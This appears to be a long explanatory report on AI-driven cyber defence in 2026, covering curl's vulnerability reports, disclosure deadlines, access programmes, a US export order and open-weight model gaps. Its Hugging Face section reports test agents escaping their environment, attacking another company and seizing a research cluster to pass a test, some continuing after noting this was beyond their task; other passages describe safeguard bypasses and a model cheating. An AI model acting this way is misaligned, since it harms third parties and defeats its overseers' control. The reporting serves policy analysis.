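Only 11% of curl's 45 reports were vulnerabilities, while Anthropic gives a rate of 94.2% for the findings that outside firms have checked. Most of this gap comes from what each side counts. The firms count any real bug, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers don't plan to fix it. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's reports (91%) were right. Curl's maintainers have also become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" much too freely.

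Stenberg's team still had to read them all. He complained that AI-written reports are far too long, and that only some of the suggested patches were close to what curl needed. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. Eleven remained unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg said curl might reconsider its participation if the findings stayed this minor.

In October, before curl joined, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all of curl's key maintainers felt strained and overloaded by an "avalanche" of reports from many sources. Since 26 October they have therefore handled flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them, and kept reports of high and critical flaws private. Attackers can read the public reports too, so the policy depends on the maintainers recognising serious flaws.

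Some of Stenberg's readers told him to ignore anything that AI had helped to write. In response, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) argues that the reports are typically accurate, and that leaving a real flaw open because AI found it would only put users at risk. Maintainers therefore can't solve the problem by refusing the work.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

Anthropic will give maintainers less time from 1 January 2027. It will publish high and critical flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. It will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30, and share full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the industry settled on 90 days when two people rarely found the same flaw independently,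 so a flaw could be expected to stay secret for months. Now a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and Anthropic is seeing more of these rediscoveries.

VulnCheck had raised this danger in June, when it asked how many of the unreported flaws attackers would find and use before Anthropic reported them. The shorter deadline addresses only part of the problem. It starts when Anthropic reports a flaw, so it doesn't cover the thousands of candidate flaws that nobody has reviewed or the confirmed flaws still waiting to be reported.

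The case for a shorter period depends on whether maintainers can meet it. In May, Anthropic said that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would leave time to spare. But that average probably covers only the flaws that maintainers patched, and by November they hadn't patched most of the findings reported to them. If Anthropic publishes a flaw before it is patched, attackers learn about it when users can't yet fix it, but if Anthropic waits, attackers with their own models may find it while users don't know they are at risk. The right deadline depends on how often attackers rediscover these flaws, and Anthropic hasn't published a figure for that.

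The policy has some exceptions. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and the new periods don't apply to unreviewed reports from OSS Scanner. Anthropic also has a backlog of serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago and should already have published under its old rules. The maintainers of the affected software have another 30 days.

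Anthropic admits that shorter periods may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. In August it set up a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. TNW (2026) reports that the grants will pay for repairing flaws in widely used projects, automating that work and designing software that rules out whole classes of attack. The credits are for using Anthropic's models, which can draft patches, but a project like curl is short of experienced people to check those patches.

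Hospitals will have less time too. A supplier that meets the new deadline will send its patch sooner, but the full details of the flaw will become public 30 days later. A hospital that takes two months to test and install updates will still be unpatched during the second month, when attackers can read those details.

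## Trusted access programmes and government limits on them

Anthropic invited every organisation that joined Project Glasswing, about 200 by June 2026. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran programmes open to applications from the many other people who defend computers, from freelance researchers to the staff of a small town's water supplier. Applicants proved who they were, and the company then relaxed some safeguards for them. The US government can overrule the companies' choices about who gets access. In June it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use them.

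### Three ways to favour defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, named this strategy "differential access" in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches for developers whose models have useful hacking skills.

| Approach | Kind of ability | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk | Opens the model to all and encourages defenders to adopt it |
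| Manage Access | Medium risk | Controls distribution and puts certain defenders first |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, comparable to a state's hackers | Gives the model only to selected defenders |

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because the aim is to increase their advantage over attackers, and withholding the model from everyone would help neither side.

IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes how a developer chooses among the three approaches. The developer first tests what the model can do for attackers and defenders, and estimates what others could get it to do by training it further or connecting it to tools. It then sets a goal, such as giving researchers an early chance to find flaws. Next it assesses possible users by how securely they could handle the model and how much everyone else depends on them.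 It then picks an approach and works out the technical controls. The two criteria for assessing users can conflict. A rural hospital, for example, is vital to its patients but may have no staff who could run such a model safely.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall a proposal from the 2025 report, which they helped to write. The proposal was for a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", small coalitions in which AI developers would work with organisations such as Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Many others rely on these organisations' software, so each flaw they fix protects a large number of users. All three became Glasswing partners the following April.

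Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. OpenAI's programme is nearer to Manage Access, with more users and several levels of permission.

### What OpenAI lets verified defenders do

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could get access by passing an automated identity check, and a limited number of organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a finished program without its source code. A hospital, for example, may not have the source code of the records software it buys.

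Checking users' identities supplies some of the context that a model can't get from the request itself. A request for an exploit is much less likely to be part of an attack if OpenAI knows that it comes from a bank's security team, so the company can answer it with less risk.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels that users had in May.

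| Level | Who gets it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General help, including safe ways to check for a known flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Analysis of malicious software, and exploits for testing patches in a controlled setting |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised test attacks on working systems |

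The top level offers barely more capability than the others. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model at that level, mainly to refuse fewer requests, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. The company recommends the middle level for most defenders, but even there it blocks requests to steal passwords, hide inside a network, spread malicious software or break into other people's systems.

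An identity check can't prove that an engineer has permission to test a particular system. OpenAI says it needs more confidence about which systems users are targeting, and whether they have authorisation, before broadening access. A criminal might also steal a verified user's account, so since 1 June individuals who use the most permissive models have had to use phishing-resistant logins.

The company also wants to monitor for misuse, so it may restrict customers who ask it not to keep records of their requests. This could be a problem for a hospital, which has good reasons to keep its data off another company's servers.

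### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

The early members were mostly large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and Cloudflare among them. The US and British government institutes that test AI models also received GPT-5.4-Cyber to examine its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for teams that secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

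In June, OpenAI expanded its work with defenders under the name Daybreak. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to join Patch the Planet, an effort to fix the security flaws that are found. OpenAI founded it with Trail of Bits, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge.

Daybreak now has two parts. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders OpenAI's main models for common tasks, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using them, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

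In that announcement, OpenAI committed $1 billion, which it wants defenders to use within six months. The commitment covers subsidised access, training and technical help, with priority for water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. Much of the $1 billion will presumably be provided as OpenAI's own products, at prices OpenAI sets, so a water supplier couldn't spend that part on replacing an old control system or hiring an engineer.

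OpenAI does offer some help from people through a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares warnings about attacks and helps thousands of US public bodies respond to them. An initial group of public-sector and water-system staff will receive training and hands-on help in checking findings and arranging repairs. MS-ISAC also serves public hospitals, so they might benefit if the pilot grows.

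Governments outside the United States have also joined. On 23 September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine to help defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reports that the Ukrainian digital ministry now uses the programme, and that NATO's core institutions and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access.

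The headline figure for NATO is up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). This shows heavy use, but not whether NATO's networks are safer. The head of the NATO agency responsible effectively acknowledged this in Zorz's article, saying that the agency still wanted to understand its usage patterns and costs and to evaluate competing products.

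ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and another EU team also reviewed 27 software projects with models from several developers. Maintainers assessed 88 possible problems and confirmed 95% of them. Confirmed problems are not necessarily dangerous, as curl's experience with Anthropic's reports showed.

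The most useful result comes from Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, whose researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. The researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that these stopped the attacks it had seen.

These are individual successes, with no comparison group like the one in Mosk's study of Glasswing. The Polish and European teams were also experienced, so a small water supplier may not get similar results with the same models.

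### Anthropic's version

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests and outputs. When the classifiers block a request about hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program for reduced safeguards, but only on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and the latest Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing's members are moving to a tier called Specialized Access. Since every tier includes the same leading models, the tiers probably differ mainly in what the safeguards allow, as OpenAI's levels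 do.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes have become more alike. OpenAI began with broad access and added stricter checks for its most permissive models, while Anthropic began with a short list of partners and opened applications later. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to customers on paid plans, including individual plans. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic reviews the applications itself and blocks prohibited uses even for accepted applicants. OpenAI wants to automate more of its decisions.

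Anthropic has also found a way to help defenders without vetting each of them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A security product can instead run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a suggested patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's own code scanner already works this way, and other security companies are building the model into their products.

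This seems a better fit for most hospitals than a verified account, because their staff could keep using a familiar product and wouldn't have to learn to direct a powerful model. But the product can do only what its maker planned, so an investigator facing an unusual break-in may still need direct access to the model.

### The June restriction

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

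The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

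If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing with other models is sensible and resembles the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open-weight models. The government may also have worried about what a similar bypass would reveal next.

The Commerce Department cited two powers as its legal basis, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence from a particular company when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in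 countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

The department had never used these powers in this way. An earlier rule had covered a model's parameters, which a foreign buyer could copy and keep, but Fable 5's users never receive its parameters. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that concern to require licences for foreigners from every country. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the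 order.

Access came back in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The order takes effect, and Anthropic turns off both models |
| 26 June | The department exempts "certain trusted partners", so approved US organisations can use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Approved US defenders of critical infrastructure therefore lost Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and the public lost Fable 5 for 19 days. The exemption also covered foreign staff at the approved partners and at Anthropic. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to Glasswing members in other countries and to the remaining US members.

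The government also influenced OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the new model to government-approved partners at the administration's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step before a wider release.

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic doesn't think anyone can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. It had earlier warned that applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

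Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so that a minor bypass doesn't cause the same alarm as a serious one. Anthropic proposes four questions: how much the bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. The scale won't settle every dispute, because a government may give more weight than a company does to a small chance of a severe attack.

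### Defenders in allied countries

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had just gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Ten days later, the US government barred foreigners from accessing the model's successor.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to leading models is becoming part of a country's defences, and that allies now know they can lose it in a day. Government users and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Some companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might become unavailable overnight. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that the episode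 led US allies to call for their own AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States once deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. But training a leading AI model is beyond most countries' means, so they recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access, computing centres under national control, regional cooperation, and open-weight models as a reserve. Open-weight models are only a partial substitute while the best of them remain weaker at hacking tasks than the best closed models.

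The immediate loss of protection was probably small. The models had been available for three days, and, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge, most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The precedent matters more, because if the Commerce Department's reading of the law is correct, it could also require licences for the models that OpenAI later offered to NATO and Ukraine. A Ukrainian power company that depended on Daybreak would then need a fallback in case the US government withdrew access.

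### A clearinghouse for flaws

Ten days before the restriction, on 2 June, a White House executive order had set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. Section 2(d) of the order also established a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, run jointly by several government agencies. Anthropic has promised to take part, to give government testers earlier access to important models and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses.

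A clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports, a problem that Glasswing exposed. Several companies' models are now searching the same software, so a maintainer may receive reports of the same flaw from each company. If the companies sent their findings to the clearinghouse first, its staff could merge the duplicates and decide which repairs were most urgent. The clearinghouse would need enough skilled staff to do this, or the backlog would move from the maintainers to the government. It would also be an attractive target for attackers, because it would hold details of many unpatched flaws.

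### Refusing honest users

The classifier that ended the June dispute also made Fable 5 less useful to defenders. Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably innocent requests, so that any request that narrowly got past them would still be far from dangerous.

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate filter can block more honest people than attackers. Suppose 10,000 people ask for help with code in a day, and ten of them are attackers. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests will stop about 100 of them, ten times the number of attackers. If the developer makes the filter stricter to catch one more attacker, it may block hundreds more honest requests.

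Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 softens the effect, since that model can still do a good deal of security work. Verifying users helps more, because a vetted group should contain far fewer attackers, so the developer can loosen the filter for that group without increasing the risk. But applying takes time, and a hospital that discovers the public model's limits during a break-in may not be able to wait for approval, so its staff would need to apply before an emergency.

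### Who chooses the defenders

The companies that sell the models currently decide, for the most part, who counts as a defender, and they make money from the arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the best model may find flaws that its competitors can't, so Anthropic's decision could affect which firms survive.

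OpenAI tried to answer this worry in April, when it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria and to increasingly automate how it applies them. This should reduce favouritism, but OpenAI still writes the criteria and can change them. An automated check may also work better for a bank with a well-documented security team than for a self-taught researcher who has found serious flaws under a pseudonym.

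Giving the choice to the government would create other problems. In June, the Commerce Department approved a list of trusted partners without publishing criteria for the restriction, while Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Anthropic now wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually run such projects. This would be an improvement because the body would have no models to sell, but it would need developers' cooperation to check what their models can do.

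Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but say another drawback is that outsiders find it harder to verify a developer's claims about a model that few people can use. This makes it difficult to judge whether a restriction was necessary.

### Small firms and old systems

Restricted access could also widen the gap between large and small organisations. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that high prices and changing rules make it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced US models consistently. These firms are frequent targets. At least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees.

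The experts Axios interviewed reply that such firms can manage without the best models. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, said that most companies could run an existing, cheaper model on their own code and would find plenty of flaws. Aisle, a company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. This is only one batch of flaws from one project, but it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could repeat what Fable 5 had done. Only about a quarter of the attacks on smaller companies exploited a software flaw, so better control over passwords and access to data may protect them more than any bug-finding tool.

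If cheap models can find serious flaws, a small firm has good reason not to panic, but the case for restricting the best models is weaker because criminals can use the cheap ones too. The advice to search one's own code is also of little use to a hospital or shop that buys all its software.

Organisations with old systems and few specialists, which Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations, have the hardest time. Free access to a model may do little for them. Hospital staff, for example, have to check that a tool won't interrupt patient care, supervise it and test each patch before installing it. They have reason to be careful, since a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

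Ee and Kraprayoon think the market will be slow to help these organisations, because they are a small, fragmented group of customers with unusual needs. They want governments to lead something like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid vaccines. Officials would first decide who needs help most urgently. They could start with security and cloud companies that already serve thousands of customers, or with services such as water and electricity whose failure would do the most damage.

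Developers and security companies would then turn general models into tools for particular workplaces. ARPA-H, DARPA's partner in the AI Cyber Challenge, is already doing this for hospitals through its UPGRADE programme, which is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws. One of its teams is building simulated copies of hospital networks so that engineers can check whether a patch would break something before installing it on a ward.

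Finally, skilled people are needed to get the tools working. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities, and perhaps creating a national service programme to train them. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC offers some of this help on a small scale. Training enough people could take years, but Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that the best closed models are about eight months ahead of open-weight ones.

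## How long defenders stay ahead: the Hugging Face incident and the autumn 2026 attacks

Early access to a strong model helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers get something comparable. Events in the second half of 2026 tested whether they could. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. About six weeks later, anyone could download a model that wrote exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview. In the autumn, authorities in three countries reported a surge in attacks, many of which used AI.

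### A test that became a break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and login credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that autonomous AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the models it hosts for the public, and it didn't know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

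OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could write exploits (OpenAI, 2026). To find their limits, it used versions that refused fewer requests and left out the filters that apply to customers. The agents worked in a closed environment that was not supposed to have access to the open internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from August, attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

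The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. They got out of the closed environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that they spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read online that the test also checked how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

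OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed them reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand how significant this was. Staff repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, and the agents soon got out again. Hugging Face had already published its disclosure when OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. That day, the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

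Many news reports said the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this phrase moves the blame away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They say the models followed their instructions. OpenAI's August account supports their point about blame better than their point about instructions. The company already had a system for monitoring its agents' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But some agents refused to take part, while others wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then carried on. Better isolation would have contained those agents but wouldn't have corrected their behaviour.

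Nobody intended this attack, so a threat model built around criminals would have left it out. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the attack because it checked for unusual activity from any source.

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Two representatives in Congress cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's duty to report incidents doesn't apply to structured testing, so OpenAI might not have had to report this one.

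### Which models each side could use

Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

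So the attacking agents worked with reduced safeguards, while the defenders ran into full ones. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. It doesn't treat this difference in safeguards as a reason to remove them from commercial models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme only after the break-in.

The software developer Simon Willison calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar lesson and called for broad access to AI for every defender. His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The delay was still real, but advance approval from a commercial provider might have prevented it as effectively as an open-weight model.

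OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it needed stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It also expected many other developers' models, including open ones, to be able to do the same soon.

### How far behind the open models are

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how unusual Mythos Preview was when Anthropic restricted it in April. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

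The model's lead in finding flaws is less clear. Glasswing's partners disclosed far more flaws than before, but they were also spending much more on the search, and older models were already good at it. If the lead was small, the restriction mainly withheld the ability to write exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do because a software maker can fix a flaw without fully exploiting it.

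The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model from four months earlier. The last row of the table comes from later reports on GLM-5.3.

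| Closed model | Open-weight model of similar ability | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attack on a simulated company network | Almost 7 months |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 (about the end of August 2026) | Writing exploits | About 5 months |

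The last gap is surprisingly short. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, other closed models should have caught up around November 2026. Open models, with their usual lag, would have followed between March and June 2027. AISI had warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the jump that closed models made in spring 2026.

In July, it looked as if they wouldn't do so soon. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just launched Kimi K3, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. It did complete the attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but the network was undefended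 and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test. This is weak evidence because Epoch AI had already judged that leading models were close to CyberGym's maximum score. In a more informative comparison of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

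Anthropic's researchers concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's own Fable 5 in June. Anthropic repaired them, as a closed model's developer can do after release, but Z.ai can't repair copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

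Z.ai also gave defenders a short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. Two weeks is enough to test a model, but few software makers could find serious flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes in that time.

GLM-5.3 also has weaknesses that would hinder an attacker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model could complete some multistage attacks but violated instructions in separate tests. Anthropic saw a similar problem in the largely automated spying campaign of 2025, when its model invented results and the attackers had to check its work.

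Attackers also benefit from falling prices. At the prices AISI used, one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far through the network, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These prices exclude the people and equipment that a real attack requires, but they still suggest that an attacker who can tolerate many failures could make dozens of attempts for the former price of one.

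### The "defender's window"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender's Window* in August that defenders still had time if they moved quickly. He expected the open-weight model due at the end of that month to make threats grow much faster. He thought AI might eventually favour defenders, because models could learn to write very secure code and could prove mathematically that a program is free of certain flaws. Until then, he wanted companies to check their most exposed systems immediately, work through their backlog of known flaws and get approval for investigative tools before a break-in.

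Brockman's own example was his personal website, where a public OpenAI model found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. The site is a few simple pages that he controls completely, and hardly anyone would have noticed if a repair had gone wrong. A hospital could use similar help, but its records system is much harder to change safely, and often only the supplier can do it.

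OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, addresses this problem more directly. It asks governments to pay for defences at essential services that lack money or staff, and AI companies to provide funding and hands-on help as well as their models. If installing a patch would disrupt an essential service, the letter recommends that staff use other protections and test them. For example, a hospital could disconnect an old scanner from the internet until its maker supplies a safe update.

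The five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were enough for some repairs. The large software makers in Glasswing had their own staff to fix the flaws they found. But by early November, two months after GLM-5.3 became available, open-source maintainers hadn't patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and many organisations are slow to install patches. The head start therefore helped organisations that write and run their own software much more than those that depend on others for repairs.

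Lawfare describes a call to action from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Lawfare's reading, the alliance no longer thinks anyone can keep AI's hacking skills away from malicious users and wants organisations to prepare for faster attacks.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the NCSC didn't consider them novel. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

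Breaches by unauthorised access seem to have risen steeply in Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of such breaches in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count also includes breaches that didn't involve AI, and one attack on a shared supplier can lead to many reports.

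The FBI's December warning about attacks on critical infrastructure also recommended ordinary security measures.

The rise began soon after GLM-5.3 became available, but that doesn't prove the model caused it. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a public link is only modest evidence, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a complete record of its intruder's actions and still couldn't identify the model.

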